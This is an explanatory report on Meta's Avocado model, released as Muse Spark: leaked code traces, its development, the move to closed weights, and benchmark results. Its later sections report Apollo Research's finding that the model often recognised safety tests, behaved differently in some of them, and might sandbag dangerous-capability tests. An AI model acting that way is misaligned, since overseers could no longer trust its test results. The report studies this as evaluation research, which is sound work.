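# Meta's Avocado model and the agent features found in Meta AI in February 2026

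## What TestingCatalog found in Meta AI on 8 February 2026

Avocado was the internal codename of a large language model that Meta released on 8 April 2026 as Muse Spark. Two months earlier, on 8 February, the news site TestingCatalog reported signs of the model inside Meta AI, Meta's chatbot assistant. The site also found signs of features that would let the assistant act for its users: links to their email and calendars, scheduled tasks, an agent that operates a web browser, and a connection to an open-source agent named OpenClaw.

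People can type or talk to Meta AI on its own website and app, and inside WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook and Messenger. In October 2025 Meta announced that from 16 December it would use those conversations to personalise advertising and other content. In *Call for FTC Oversight, Investigation, and Suspension of Meta’s AI Chatbot Advertising* (2025), a letter published by the privacy group EPIC, thirty-six organisations asked the US Federal Trade Commission to step in. The assistant also lacked new technology. During 2025 Meta hired prominent researchers from its rivals and later laid off hundreds of people in its AI units, and according to the press article *Meta's Secret Weapon in the AI Race*, internal strife stalled any major release. Meanwhile, Google released Gemini 3 and OpenAI released GPT-5.2.

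A large language model is a program that is trained on very large amounts of text and writes new text in reply to what a person writes. The software developer Simon Willison notes on his weblog that this is the technology behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Meta AI is a product, a website and a set of apps with one or more models behind them. Meta can change which model answers a question without changing anything on the screen, which caused much of the doubt about Avocado in February.

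A model on its own only produces text. To do anything else, it makes a tool call, which is a structured request that other software carries out. If someone asks an assistant whether they are free on Thursday, the model writes a request naming the calendar tool and the date, the software returns the calendar entries, and the model uses them to write an answer. An agent is a language model that does this in a loop, choosing each tool call based on the last result, so that it can take several actions towards a goal. The Verge gives a similar explanation, according to the Ukrainian summary in InternetUA's *Meta та OpenAI просувають ШІ-агентів Muse і Dots для повсякденних завдань* (2026). It describes an agent as a language model plus software that lets it use a computer and a browser and work through a series of steps without constantly going back to the user. The surrounding software can also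 refuse a request. In Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026, the model suggests an action and a separate component named Sentinel allows it, blocks it or sends it to the user for approval, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026).

### How an unreleased feature comes to light

A modern website is largely a program that the visitor's browser downloads and runs. The download includes menu text, setting names and screen layouts, often including some for features the company has not released. Developers publish this code early and keep it switched off behind a feature flag, a setting that the company can turn on for its own staff, for a random sample of users or for one country at a time. Anyone can search the downloaded files for new names, and with some skill can make the browser display a hidden screen. A name, menu or setting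 found this way is called a code trace. The downloaded files don't show what happens on the company's servers, where a chatbot's model runs.

TestingCatalog specialises in this kind of search. Alexey Shabanov, who runs it from Berlin, started it in 2014 as a community of Android beta testers. It became a catalogue of beta apps in 2016 and a news site about unreleased app features in 2018. According to TestingCatalog's *About us*, its contributors watch live products, public builds, developer documentation and "public product assets", follow up on other people's discoveries, and test features themselves where they can. They use AI tools for editing and production. The site carries sponsored posts, which it promises to disclose. Its newsletter in the week after the Meta report had referral links to several products, including one made by Manus, an agent company mentioned in that report.

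The same page sets out five labels for evidence:

- "Confirmed" stands for official announcements and public documentation.
- "Rolling out" means that some users can see the feature.
- "Testing" covers features that appear in experiments, have limited access or behave like an early product.
- "Rumor / Speculation" is for what no official source has confirmed.
- "Analysis" marks the site's own interpretation.

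Several of the February finds were only names in code files. Nobody outside Meta has seen these features work, so they are closer to speculation than to "Testing".

### What some users could already see

TestingCatalog's *Meta AI redies Avacado, Manus Agent and OpenClaw integration* (2026) (misspellings in the original) begins with features already visible to ordinary users. Meta had refreshed the Meta AI website and updated the app, and users had noticed a new selector with two settings, Fast and Thinking. On the web, some also saw a prompt to connect Gmail, Google Calendar, Microsoft Outlook or Outlook Calendar. The settings menu had a new Memory section. TestingCatalog wrote that Meta AI users "should already be able to see and test all these features", but did not confirm that everyone could.

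The connection prompt left the most questions unanswered. It looked like the connectors in other assistants, and TestingCatalog inferred that Meta AI would support the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. TestingCatalog qualified this inference with "if that reading is correct", and its report describes no trial in which Meta AI read an email or a calendar entry. The prompt is good evidence that Meta was offering the connection to somebody, but it doesn't show how well the connection worked.

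On 20 December 2025, TestingCatalog listed memories and custom prompts as hidden features in Meta AI's settings. Seven weeks later, Memory was no longer hidden. The February report does not mention custom prompts.

### The Avocado mode

Besides Fast and Thinking, TestingCatalog found several modes that seemed to be for Meta's own development and testing. Two of them were named Avocado and Avocado Thinking, but only Avocado answered questions. TestingCatalog called the answers "not great" but could not tell whether they came from the new model or from an existing one to which Meta's servers were routing the questions. TestingCatalog wrote that if they did come from the new model, Meta would be in a very bad position and should not release it.

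A reply to a request is better evidence than a name in a file. But the browser only displays the mode's name, and the model is selected on the server, so nobody outside Meta could be confident which model wrote the replies. The code also had references to Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude, apparently for internal tests, and in late March the evidence in TestingCatalog's *Meta tests Avocado 9B, Avocado Mango Agent, and more* suggested that Meta AI was still sending some requests to Gemini. The poor answers from February are therefore very weak evidence of how good Avocado was.

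Bloomberg's *Inside Meta’s Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* (2025) had reported the codename Avocado two months earlier, citing people inside the company, along with an expected debut in the spring. TestingCatalog added that Meta had connected something called Avocado to its consumer product.

TestingCatalog repeated a recent report that Avocado was "the best model among current top models". This probably comes from an internal Meta memo that The Information had obtained, but the memo's claim was narrower. According to The Decoder's *Meta's internal memo signals AI comeback after rocky year*, the memo put Avocado ahead of the best freely available models in knowledge, visual perception and multilingual performance. That comparison left out the strongest competitors, Gemini, GPT and Claude, which are not freely available.

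### Traces and unfinished screens

Everything else was either a name in the code or a screen that did not yet work. The most developed of these was Tasks, a menu where users would schedule recurring prompts. TestingCatalog had a picture of it.

Six weeks earlier, Meta had announced that it was buying Manus, for a reported $2 billion according to Fortune's *Meta claims ‘no continuing Chinese ownership interests in Manus AI’* (2025). The code now included references to a Manus agent and a browser agent, and a model named Sierra seemed to stand for the browser agent. TestingCatalog understood Big Brain to be a mode that would run several agents in parallel and return the best output. References to an "OpenClaw agent" also appeared across the code. TestingCatalog described this as "something close to an OpenClaw integration", in which people might use any model by entering their own API key,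 a password-like code that gives software access to a model and charges the use to an account.

People could already talk to Meta AI, but the code pointed to voice agents, which would presumably take actions on spoken instructions. The report lists no such actions. TestingCatalog thought the code referred to an earlier implementation of agents in Meta AI, and noted that the testers had been using the personality of Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. It judged that neither the voice agents nor the browser agent had reached a final stage.

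That spring, Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is working on AI agents* briefly mentioned a reported AI clone of Zuckerberg, developed under his supervision. The clone and the test voice may belong to one project, but no evidence connects them. On 12 May, Meta released a voice mode that ran on Muse Spark, with faster spoken replies and live camera recognition, according to TestingCatalog. This improved voice chat, but it is unclear whether it used anything from the February voice agents.

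In February, Meta AI's code contained a shopping assistant that did not work. By 2 March, TestingCatalog was describing a web test that let US users search for products and scroll through rows of item cards, and the May release included a shopping mode. The item cards may also explain a set of placeholders found in February under the name RUX Playground. TestingCatalog thought these were for testing replies shown as cards, such as a weather forecast or a share price.

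### What a trace is evidence of

A trace shows that somebody at Meta wrote the name or built the screen. It is stronger evidence than an anonymous rumour because other people can, in principle, download the same files and check. Checking was harder in this case because the text of the report quotes no code and names no files. Readers had to rely on a few screenshots and TestingCatalog's account.

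Some of the traces may come from older work. The voice agents seemed to refer to an earlier implementation, and Big Brain resembled something Meta had planned the year before for its Llama models, which preceded Avocado. Software companies often leave code in place after abandoning a feature, so a reader of the code cannot always tell an abandoned project from a new one.

The February report was least accurate about dates. TestingCatalog reasoned that the new interface had already shipped and that the remaining step could be to put Avocado behind it, so a release around February seemed plausible, with "a high chance it happens very soon". The report also speculated about a Meta advertisement at that day's Super Bowl. But training the model was a separate job from building the interface, and the model was late. According to The Decoder's *Meta delays its next AI model Avocado*, three people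 familiar with the matter told the New York Times that Meta had planned the release for mid-March and then postponed it until May at the earliest. Meta actually released the model on 8 April. Bloomberg's sources, who had spoken in December of a spring release, were more accurate than TestingCatalog's inference from the code.

The New York Times also reported that, in Meta's internal tests, Avocado beat the company's previous model but fell short of the leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in logical reasoning, programming and writing. TestingCatalog could not have established this from a mode of uncertain origin and a handful of replies, because it requires access to the model and a set of comparable tests.

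A trace also doesn't mean the feature will be released, because the company can drop it at any point before launch. About a week after the report, TestingCatalog wrote in its newsletter that the OpenClaw integration had not publicly shipped, though "the testing trail is getting louder". Some traces do lead to products. TestingCatalog's *Meta prepares Hatch Agent under waitlist and social media skills* (2026), from 7 May, was based on code for the agent that Meta launched four months later as Muse.

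The evidence for Hatch and Avocado is stronger than for the rest because journalists with sources inside or close to Meta had reported both projects before the traces turned up (the Financial Times and The Information, in the case of Hatch). A find supported by both code and insiders deserves much more confidence than one supported by code alone. TestingCatalog cited no second source in February for Tasks, Sierra or the OpenClaw agent, so it seems right to have been less confident about those at the time.

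### How other outlets retold it

TestingCatalog used "appears" and "suggests" throughout the body of its report, but was less cautious elsewhere. In the one-line summary on its list of Meta stories, it described scheduled tasks and OpenClaw compatibility as "launching soon", and it opened its post on X with "BREAKING".

PhoneArena, a site about mobile phones, credited TestingCatalog and reprinted its pictures of the connection prompt and the Tasks menu, but changed several details. It called the browser agent, a program that operates websites for the user, "a browser under development", which is a different product, though it later described Manus as an assistant that can navigate the web. It said that Meta had added Tasks to the website, and that the assistant would offer Avocado and Avocado Thinking as two options, whereas TestingCatalog had found them among internal modes. PhoneArena attributed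 the weak answers to a model still in development and left out the more important doubt, that Avocado might not have written them. It also left out OpenClaw, Sierra and Big Brain.

The Indian outlet The Mainstream made the opposite error. Its article *Meta AI may add new models agents and broader integration options* (2026), published the next day, said the new features were all in the website's code and "not yet available to users". This was true of the agents but not of the app connections, which some users had already seen. Those connections were also TestingCatalog's basis for inferring the MCP support that The Mainstream listed. The article did note that an older model might be answering in Avocado's place, and it warned that the features might never reach users. A second article, *Meta AI may get new ‘Avocado’ models, AI agents, and OpenClaw support*, repeated the warning and again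 attributed everything to "code snippets and internal references". For readers who wanted to know what to expect from Meta, this error was safer than the opposite one.

TestingCatalog had found the names Avocado, OpenClaw and Manus in the same codebase, but no plan that joined them. Later reports went beyond this evidence. By 11 February, The Prompt Edge's newsletter piece *Meta's Secret AI Weapon* had presented the three as parts of a single design, "a full AI agent ecosystem". On 18 March, The Next Web (2026) wrote that Meta AI "is preparing to integrate" Avocado, the Manus agent and OpenClaw, citing only "information surfacing from the company's internal development work". The claim probably went back to an outsider's reading of a website five weeks earlier, but readers could not tell this from the article.

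The finds only partly support a common claim in the coverage, that Meta was catching up with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. TestingCatalog wrote of an aim to "close the feature gap", PhoneArena of a gap that "might be closing", and The Mainstream of a company that had moved more slowly than those three rivals and now looked to close the gap. Meta was evidently building its own versions of features that competitors offered. TestingCatalog compared the connectors, scheduled prompts and reply cards with features that other assistants already had, and Big Brain with Grok Heavy, a mode of Elon Musk's chatbot. But a list of features that competitors already offer is evidence that Meta was behind, and most of its versions were unfinished. Catching up would also have required a model of similar quality, and the code held no information about that. TestingCatalog pointed out that Anthropic's Opus 4.6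 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had only just appeared and might overshadow whatever Meta had ready.

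## How Avocado was developed and released as Muse Spark

### Llama 4 and the new lab

Meta built Avocado to succeed Llama 4, which it released in April 2025. The company had launched the Llama series in February 2023 with open weights, so anyone could download a model's trained parameters, modify them and run them on their own machines. Nolan's *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* (2026) recounts how this gave Meta influence over what other developers built. Rivals, however, earned more by selling access to closed models. In 2024 Zuckerberg predicted that Llama would become the "most advanced in the industry". According to CNBC's *From Llamas to Avocados* (2025), Llama 4 failed to captivate developers, and its reception was a major reason for Zuckerberg's change of course.

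Llama 4 also damaged trust in Meta's test results. Meta had published scores from specialised versions that it never released, while the public version did worse. Meta later admitted this, according to *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026). Critics also made the more serious accusation that Meta had trained Llama 4 on the test questions, which a former Meta AI executive denied on X (Fortune, 2026).

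In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% nonvoting stake in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, as Meta's first chief AI officer. Wang took charge of a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. A small group within the division, named TBD Lab, developed Avocado. The group sat near Zuckerberg's office and stayed off the company's internal social network. Chris Cox, the chief product officer, no longer oversaw AI. In October Meta cut 600 jobs in the new division, and CNBC's sources linked the cuts to the departure of Yann LeCun, the company's chief AI scientist.

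### From the first reports to the delay

CNBC published the codename on 9 December 2025. Its sources said many people at Meta had expected the model before the end of the year, but Meta now planned it for the first quarter of 2026. A Meta spokesperson responded that training was on plan, with "no meaningful timing changes". A day later, Bloomberg's sources gave the timing as spring. The Wall Street Journal then reported that, in an internal question-and-answer session, Wang had described two models, both due in the first half of 2026. According to The Decoder's *Meta preps "Mango" and "Avocado" AI models for 2026*, Mango was for images and video, and Avocado was a language model that Meta was designing to be good at programming.

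Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, gave the first public praise at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 21 January. He told reporters that the new lab had delivered its first models internally that month and called them "very good", according to Dastin (2026) in *Meta Celebrates New Pre-Release AI Model Delivered Internally*. He did not say which models these were. He added that the technology was unfinished and that "a tremendous amount of work" remained after the initial training.

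Some of February's excitement came from an internal memo that Megan Fu, a product manager in Wang's division, wrote when Avocado had finished only pretraining. In pretraining, a language model picks up patterns and facts from a very large body of data, and the result is called a base model. In post-training, developers refine that model for particular tasks, such as answering questions. According to The Decoder, the freely available models that Avocado outperformed were also base models, but Fu wrote that in some areas Avocado could already compete with leading models that had completed both phases. Her claim did not cover reasoning, programming or writing, where Avocado later fell short.

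Fu's memo also described Avocado as ten times more efficient in its use of computing power than Llama 4 Maverick, and a hundred times more efficient than Behemoth, another earlier Meta model. Meta's technical post of 8 April, also titled *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), explains the comparison with Maverick. Researchers trained a series of small models with the new method and fitted a scaling law, a curve that relates computing power to performance. From the curve, they estimated that the new method could match Maverick with less than a tenth of the computing power. This efficiency would help Meta train the larger models it wanted to build next, but a model can need little computing power to train and still perform worse than its competitors.

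When the New York Times reported the delay on 12 March, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters to expect the model in May or June and said its performance fell between Google's Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3, according to *Meta Delays Avocado AI Model Debut, May License Gemini in Interim* (Rajan, Nair and Paul, 2026). A Meta spokesperson said the next model would be good but that its main purpose was to "show the rapid trajectory we're on". Meta was already planning a successor codenamed Watermelon.

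The delay turned out to be short. Meta released the model on 8 April, eight days after the end of the quarter that CNBC's sources had named. It is unclear whether the work went faster than expected or Meta decided to release a model it had earlier thought too weak.

### Which model answers a request

When someone picks a mode in a chatbot's menu and asks a question, the browser sends both to the company's servers. A program there, often called a router, passes the question to a model. This may be the model named in the menu, an older one, or another company's model reached over the internet.

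Companies have ordinary reasons to use a model other than the one named in the menu. A developer may add a menu entry before the new model is ready and connect it to the old one until then. A router can save money by sending easy questions to a small model. The company may also be running an A/B test, which gives different users different models and compares the results.

This leaves at least three explanations for the poor answers from the Avocado mode in February. TestingCatalog suspected that an existing model had written them, which is plausible because Llama 4 was still powering the assistant at the beginning of April. Avocado may also have written them with much of its post-training still to do, which would fit Bosworth's remarks and Fu's memo. Both explanations remain possible, but later evidence counts against the third, that Avocado was simply a bad model. It beat Meta's previous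 model in the company's internal tests, and TestingCatalog liked what it saw in April.

### Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude inside Meta AI

Meta had discussed using other companies' models months before the February code, which contained entries for Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude. In August 2025 Huang and Palazzolo reported in *Meta's AI Leaders Discuss Using Google, OpenAI Models in Apps* that leaders of the new lab had discussed having Gemini answer users' text questions in Meta AI. A second source told them of similar discussions about OpenAI's models. Vibes, the feed of AI-generated videos that Meta launched that September, relied on models from two outside suppliers, Midjourney and Black Forest Labs.

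The menu entries alone are consistent with several uses. For example, engineers building a new model need to compare its answers with those of the best competitors, and a menu that lists all of them makes this easy.

The evidence for Gemini became stronger in March. TestingCatalog's *Meta starts testing AI Shopping features in Meta AI assistant* reported that Meta was sending some search queries to Gemini 3 models. Around the middle of the month, the site's Telegram channel repeated that Meta had been testing Gemini for search. TestingCatalog cited a "system prompt response" as evidence, apparently the assistant's answer to a request for its hidden instructions. On 29 March, the site described A/B tests comparing Gemini-based answers with those from versions of Avocado.

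An assistant's account of its own instructions is useful but imperfect evidence. Language models sometimes invent such text, and they can name the wrong company as their maker, partly because their training data contains the output of other chatbots. The finding is more credible because TestingCatalog reported it several times in one month and it fits what journalists had heard from inside Meta. However, the articles quote no confirmation from Meta and do not estimate how many requests went to Gemini.

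The New York Times had reported that Meta's AI leaders had discussed licensing Gemini temporarily but had not reached a decision. TestingCatalog overstated the evidence when it wrote that the A/B tests confirmed this was "not merely theoretical". The tests suggest that Meta was trying Gemini out, but a company can buy access to a rival's model for a trial without agreeing to build its products on it. TestingCatalog reported no comparable routing to ChatGPT or Claude. When Muse Spark came out, Meta announced that the model now powered the assistant in the Meta AI app and on the website, and did not mention any role for Gemini.

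### The variants of March and April

By late March, the internal menu contained more names than the two Avocado modes of February. TestingCatalog listed five on 29 March and covered them again on 2 April in *Meta tests Paricado model family, Health, and Document agents* (2026).

| Label | TestingCatalog's description | Did it answer prompts? |
|---|---|---|
| Avocado 9B | A smaller version with 9 billion parameters | Yes |
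| Avocado Mango | A multimodal version, labelled "agent" and "sub-agent" | Yes |
| Avocado TH (Think Hard) | Apparently a reasoning version | Yes |
| Avocado Thinking 5.6 | The latest version of Avocado Thinking | Unclear |
| Avocado TOMM | "Tool of many models", based on Avocado | Unclear |
| Paricado | Three versions, for text conversation, for reasoning, and for understanding images and video | No |

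The menu also had a Document Agent and a Health Agent, which TestingCatalog took for internal experiments.

TestingCatalog published the prompts it had used for the April article. In several, it asked the model what it was called, who made it, how much text it could handle at once and when its knowledge ended. In others, it requested pictures made of keyboard characters. It also asked how many different eight-digit numbers can be made by arranging 2, 0, 1, 9, 20 and 19 in a row. The answer is 498, and a model gets it wrong if it overlooks that a 2 followed by a 0 looks the same as 20.

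TestingCatalog concluded that the variants' answers differed from Llama 4's. This is better evidence than the replies from February, because the site could compare several variants with the old model on the same prompts. It still doesn't show that each label matched the model producing the answers. In late March, TestingCatalog had noted that the new model solved some math problems that earlier Llama models could not, and that Gemini 3 and GPT-5 had handled the same problems months before. If some requests were going to Gemini, a correct solution to one of those problems could have come from Gemini instead.

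The site was also impressed that Avocado Mango could draw a pelican riding a bicycle, and called this a sign of multimodal ability. But the drawing was an SVG, a picture written as code, so a model that produces only text can make one. Meta's sources had used the name Mango for a separate image and video model, and it is unknown whether Avocado Mango combined the two projects or only borrowed the name.

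None of the labels clearly corresponds to the product Meta released a week later. Meta described Muse Spark as small and fast but did not publish its parameter count, so there is no good reason to identify it with Avocado 9B.

### Other companies' models in Avocado's training

Meta also reportedly used competitors' models to train Avocado. The claim comes from the Bloomberg report of December 2025, which the Los Angeles Times printed two days later under another headline. Wagner and Griffin (2025), in *Inside Meta’s gamble on monetizable AI tech*, wrote that TBD Lab was distilling from Google's Gemma, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. In distillation, developers train one model on the output of another, so the new model gains some of the older one's abilities at a lower cost.

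The claim is specific and plausible. Distillation is common, and Meta has since used it openly to make small models from Muse Spark. All three named models have open weights, so Meta could run them on its own computers. But the claim rests on a single Bloomberg report with unnamed sources. Wagner and Griffin described work in progress four months before the release, and did not say how much of the training involved these models or what they contributed. Meta has not disclosed Muse Spark's training data, so outsiders cannot check. The report is good evidence that Meta was distilling from these models in late 2025, but much weaker evidence that Muse Spark is a copy of any of them.

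It is also separate from the Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude entries in Meta AI's code, which concern the model that answers a user today. A company can train on one rival's output while sending users' questions to another rival's model.

### The release on 8 April 2026

Meta released the model as Muse Spark, and Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang* identified it as the model code-named Avocado. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes it as the first in a series in which each generation tests the methods for a larger one. It was Meta's first reasoning model, meaning it works through a problem in steps before answering, whereas the Llama models answered immediately.

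Muse Spark takes in text, images and speech. Kahn wrote that it could also produce images, but Axios and *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, list text as its only output. It can write the code for a website or a small game, which the app then displays. Users could choose between Instant and Thinking modes, with a slower Contemplating mode to follow. The assistant could divide a job among several subagents that work at the same time. In Meta's example of planning a family trip to Florida, one subagent drafts the itinerary, another compares Orlando with the Keys, and a third looks for things to do with children. More than 1,000 physicians had helped select training data for health questions.

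A Meta executive told Axios that the model did not set a new state of the art, and the company acknowledged gaps in programming and long agent tasks. These statements were more candid than the claims about Llama 4.

Meta also reported that Apollo Research, an outside group that evaluates AI models, had run safety tests on a version of the model from shortly before the release. The model often recognised that it was being tested and reasoned that it should therefore behave honestly, and it did so more often than any other model Apollo had observed. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its test results overstate how well it will behave in ordinary use. Meta found initial evidence of this effect in a small subset of its tests of the model's conduct, none of them related to hazardous abilities, and decided that this was not a reason to delay the release.

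#### Shopping mode

The release included a shopping mode, which Meta had tested on its website in March. In that test, the assistant showed its search progress. Selecting a product card opened a panel with a description and what looked like a purchase button, which TestingCatalog found locked.

Bloomberg's *Meta Tests AI Shopping Research Tool to Rival ChatGPT, Gemini* reports that a Meta spokesperson confirmed the test. When Bloomberg's reporter asked the tool for puffer jackets, it referred to her location in New York and offered women's jackets, having inferred her gender from her name. The chat linked to merchants but had no way to pay within it. The spokesperson did not answer when asked whether Meta earned commissions on these recommendations, and declined to comment on whether brands that advertise with Meta came first.

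The version released in April also drew on styling ideas and brand content from creators on Meta's apps. According to Axios, it combined the language model with data on users' interests and behaviour, which few competitors can match. On 12 May Meta added listings from Facebook Marketplace, its service for second-hand and local sales, with a map and filters for price, style and distance. Users could also name a brand or creator to browse their products. Neither announcement describes a way to pay inside the chat.

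#### Where people could use it

Muse Spark was free from launch, though Meta said it might limit heavy use. The model was available in the Meta AI app and on the website wherever these already operated, but the new features, including shopping, started in the US. Meta promised to bring the model to WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook, Messenger and its camera glasses within weeks. According to the 12 May update, the model was starting to reach those apps and Threads, and a gradual rollout on Ray-Ban Meta and Oakley Meta glasses was beginning in the US and Canada.

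Outside Meta's own products, only selected partners could try the model, through an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software send requests to another's model. Everyone else had to wait until July, when Meta released version 1.1 and opened its first paid API, according to *Meta Sparks A Price War*, another DeepLearning.AI article.

### From open weights to a closed model

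Muse Spark was Meta's sharpest break from its Llama models because nobody could download it. Kahn pointed out that it was even more closed than rivals' models, which any developer could pay to use.

Meta's April announcement gives no reason for the decision. The fullest explanations come from earlier reporting, mostly from unnamed insiders. One motive was money, as Bloomberg's sources described a model that Meta could control tightly and sell access to. Another was competition. CNBC reported that some people at Meta were upset that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had used parts of Llama's architecture in its R1 model. Wang and other leaders of the new lab also favoured closed models. Zuckerberg had publicly cited safety, writing in July 2025 that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", although a spokesperson said that month that the company's position had not changed.

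The commercial motive best explains why Meta withheld Muse Spark's weights, but it doesn't explain the first months well, since Meta had nothing to sell until July. The complaint about DeepSeek concerned architecture, and withholding the weights protects an architecture only if the company also keeps it secret, as Meta did with Muse Spark.

The closed release worried the many developers who had built projects on Llama. They could keep the Llama weights they had downloaded, but if they switched to the new model, they could not run it on their own machines or retrain it for their own purposes. *Life After Llama* called the change a significant loss for developers, because Meta had been the leading American champion of open weights. Meta's plans were also vague. The company said in its announcement that it hoped to open future versions, while Axios reported that it planned to release a version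 of Muse Spark under an open-source licence. Zuckerberg promised new open models in the Muse family, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). In July, Osmani, a software developer otherwise encouraged by Meta's progress, was still asking the company to clarify its path to open weights.

Meta partly reversed the decision that summer. On 10 August it released Muse Glimmer, a group of open models small enough to run on a laptop, and promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay the same day, arguing that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI and that American open models had to compete with Chinese ones. Nolan suggested that Meta also saw openness as a way to regain momentum after its recent models had fallen short of those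 from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Meta released the weights on 15 October as Muse Spark Open, which PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies as version 1.2. The model has 816 billion parameters, uses 42 billion at a time, and can run on two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a licence with "limited commercial terms" that lets many developers use it for free. By then Meta had a stronger model, Muse Wonder, which it kept closed. Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026) reports that Wang cited security and performance as reasons.

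## How the Avocado model and its successors performed

Muse Spark brought Meta close to the leading AI models in April 2026, although it was weaker at programming and long technical tasks. Its successors came closer over the summer, but by November Meta's Muse Wonder was 21 points behind the leader on a widely used index of model performance.

These comparisons come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. A model's score depends a good deal on who chooses the tasks and runs them. Meta publishes its own results, but its Llama 4 scores had damaged trust in them. Much of the outside evidence comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same tests on models from many developers and combines the results in its Intelligence Index. Meta gave the company early access to Muse Spark, but Artificial Analysis did the testing.

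### The first results, in April

According to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026), the model scored 52 on the index, placing fourth behind Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Llama 4 Maverick had scored 18 a year earlier. Part of the rise probably came from step-by-step reasoning, which Maverick lacked. Artificial Analysis concluded that Meta had essentially closed the gap with the leading models in one release.

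The results varied a lot by type of task. Meta published many of its own figures in the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, and *Life After Llama* lists others on health and web search.

| Test | Task | How it is scored | Who ran it | Muse Spark | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | Reply to difficult health conversations | Share of points on doctors' marking criteria | Meta | 42.8% | GPT-5.4 40.1% |
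| DeepSearchQA | Find complete sets of answers through many web searches | Correctness and completeness | Meta | 74.8% | Opus 4.6 73.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer expert-level academic questions | Share correct | Artificial Analysis | 39.9% | Gemini 3.1 Pro 44.7%, GPT-5.4 41.6% |
| MMMU-Pro | Answer university-level questions about images | Share correct | Artificial Analysis | 80.5% | Gemini 3.1 Pro 82.4% |
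| GDPval-AA | Produce documents and other professional work | Rating from paired comparisons | Artificial Analysis | 1427 | GPT-5.4 1676, Gemini 3.1 Pro 1320 |
| MLE-bench | Build models for past machine-learning competitions | Share of competitions with a medal-winning result | Meta | 15.8% | Opus 4.6 52.0%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 40.7%, GPT-5.4 18.6% |
| AIRS-Bench | Solve research problems in machine learning | 0 for the worst working solution, 100 for the best human result | Meta | 64.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro 78.5, GPT-5.4 74.3, Opus 4.6 74.1 |
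| Cybench | Solve hacking exercises | Share solved in a single attempt | Meta (Anthropic for Opus 4.6) | 65.4% | Opus 4.6 93.0% |

Health and web search were among Meta's best results. OpenAI created HealthBench and Google created DeepSearchQA, so Meta did not design either test to suit its own model. But the leads are small, and the Artificial Analysis index includes neither test. Muse Spark earned less than half of the available points on HealthBench Hard, so its lead over GPT-5.4 is not a good reason to rely on its medical answers.

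Muse Spark was close to the best models on academic questions, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro did better on images. The gap was wider in professional work. In the current form of GDPval-AA, models complete 220 tasks and submit files, which a panel of judges compares in pairs, according to Artificial Analysis. The comparisons produce an Elo rating, as in chess. GPT-5.4 led Muse Spark by 249 points, which by the usual Elo formula means that judges would prefer its work in about four comparisons out of five. Muse Spark also trailed GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on TerminalBench Hard, a set of difficult command-line tasks. It scored 92% in a simulation of telecom customer service, but other models had similarly high scores.

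The largest gap in the table, on MLE-bench, is also the least trustworthy. Meta's researchers read through the runs and found that Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro seemed to recall winning solutions to some of the competitions, probably because their training data contained them. Meta had an interest in pointing this out, but it is more plausible because GPT-5.4, a stronger model than Muse Spark overall, scored only three points higher on this test.

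AIRS-Bench is better evidence of a weakness in long technical work, since all three rivals led by about ten points or more. The hacking tests also suggest this weakness. On CyberGym, where a model has to reproduce known security flaws in real software, Muse Spark scored 43.5% and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%. The Opus 4.6 figures on both hacking tests come from Anthropic. It ran only 37 of the 40 Cybench exercises, but the three missing exercises are too few to explain the 28-point gap on that test.

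### Evaluation awareness

Apollo Research found a record rate of evaluation awareness in Muse Spark, meaning the model recognized that it was being tested. Researchers can observe this when a model mentions the test in its written reasoning. Muse Spark often labelled scenarios "alignment traps", according to The Decoder.

In its follow-up, Meta found evidence in 3 of 20 evaluations that the model's awareness of being tested changed its behaviour. This matters more than awareness alone, because a model may notice a test and still behave as it would anywhere else. These three evaluations were mostly outside tests with publicly available materials, which Meta suggested may have contributed. A model that has seen a test's scenarios during training can recognise them later.

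This awareness matters most in tests of conduct, where it can inflate scores. Muse Spark's good results on public tests of this kind should therefore carry somewhat less weight, though Meta's follow-up gives no reason to dismiss them all.

Tests of ability are less vulnerable, because a model that recognises a mathematics test still has to find the right answer. But it could do badly on purpose, for example to hide a dangerous skill. Meta did not find sufficient evidence that Muse Spark did this in the company's internal tests of dangerous abilities. The model almost never mentioned that it was in a test, but Meta could not count cases in which it recognised a test without writing so. Meta also acknowledged that a sufficiently sophisticated model could adjust its answers to make a whole set of tests look credible, and that behavioural tests alone cannot rule this out.

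Evaluation awareness is a weak reason to doubt the scores for health, search or programming. Leaked test questions and answers are a more serious problem for those scores, and any company's model can benefit from them.

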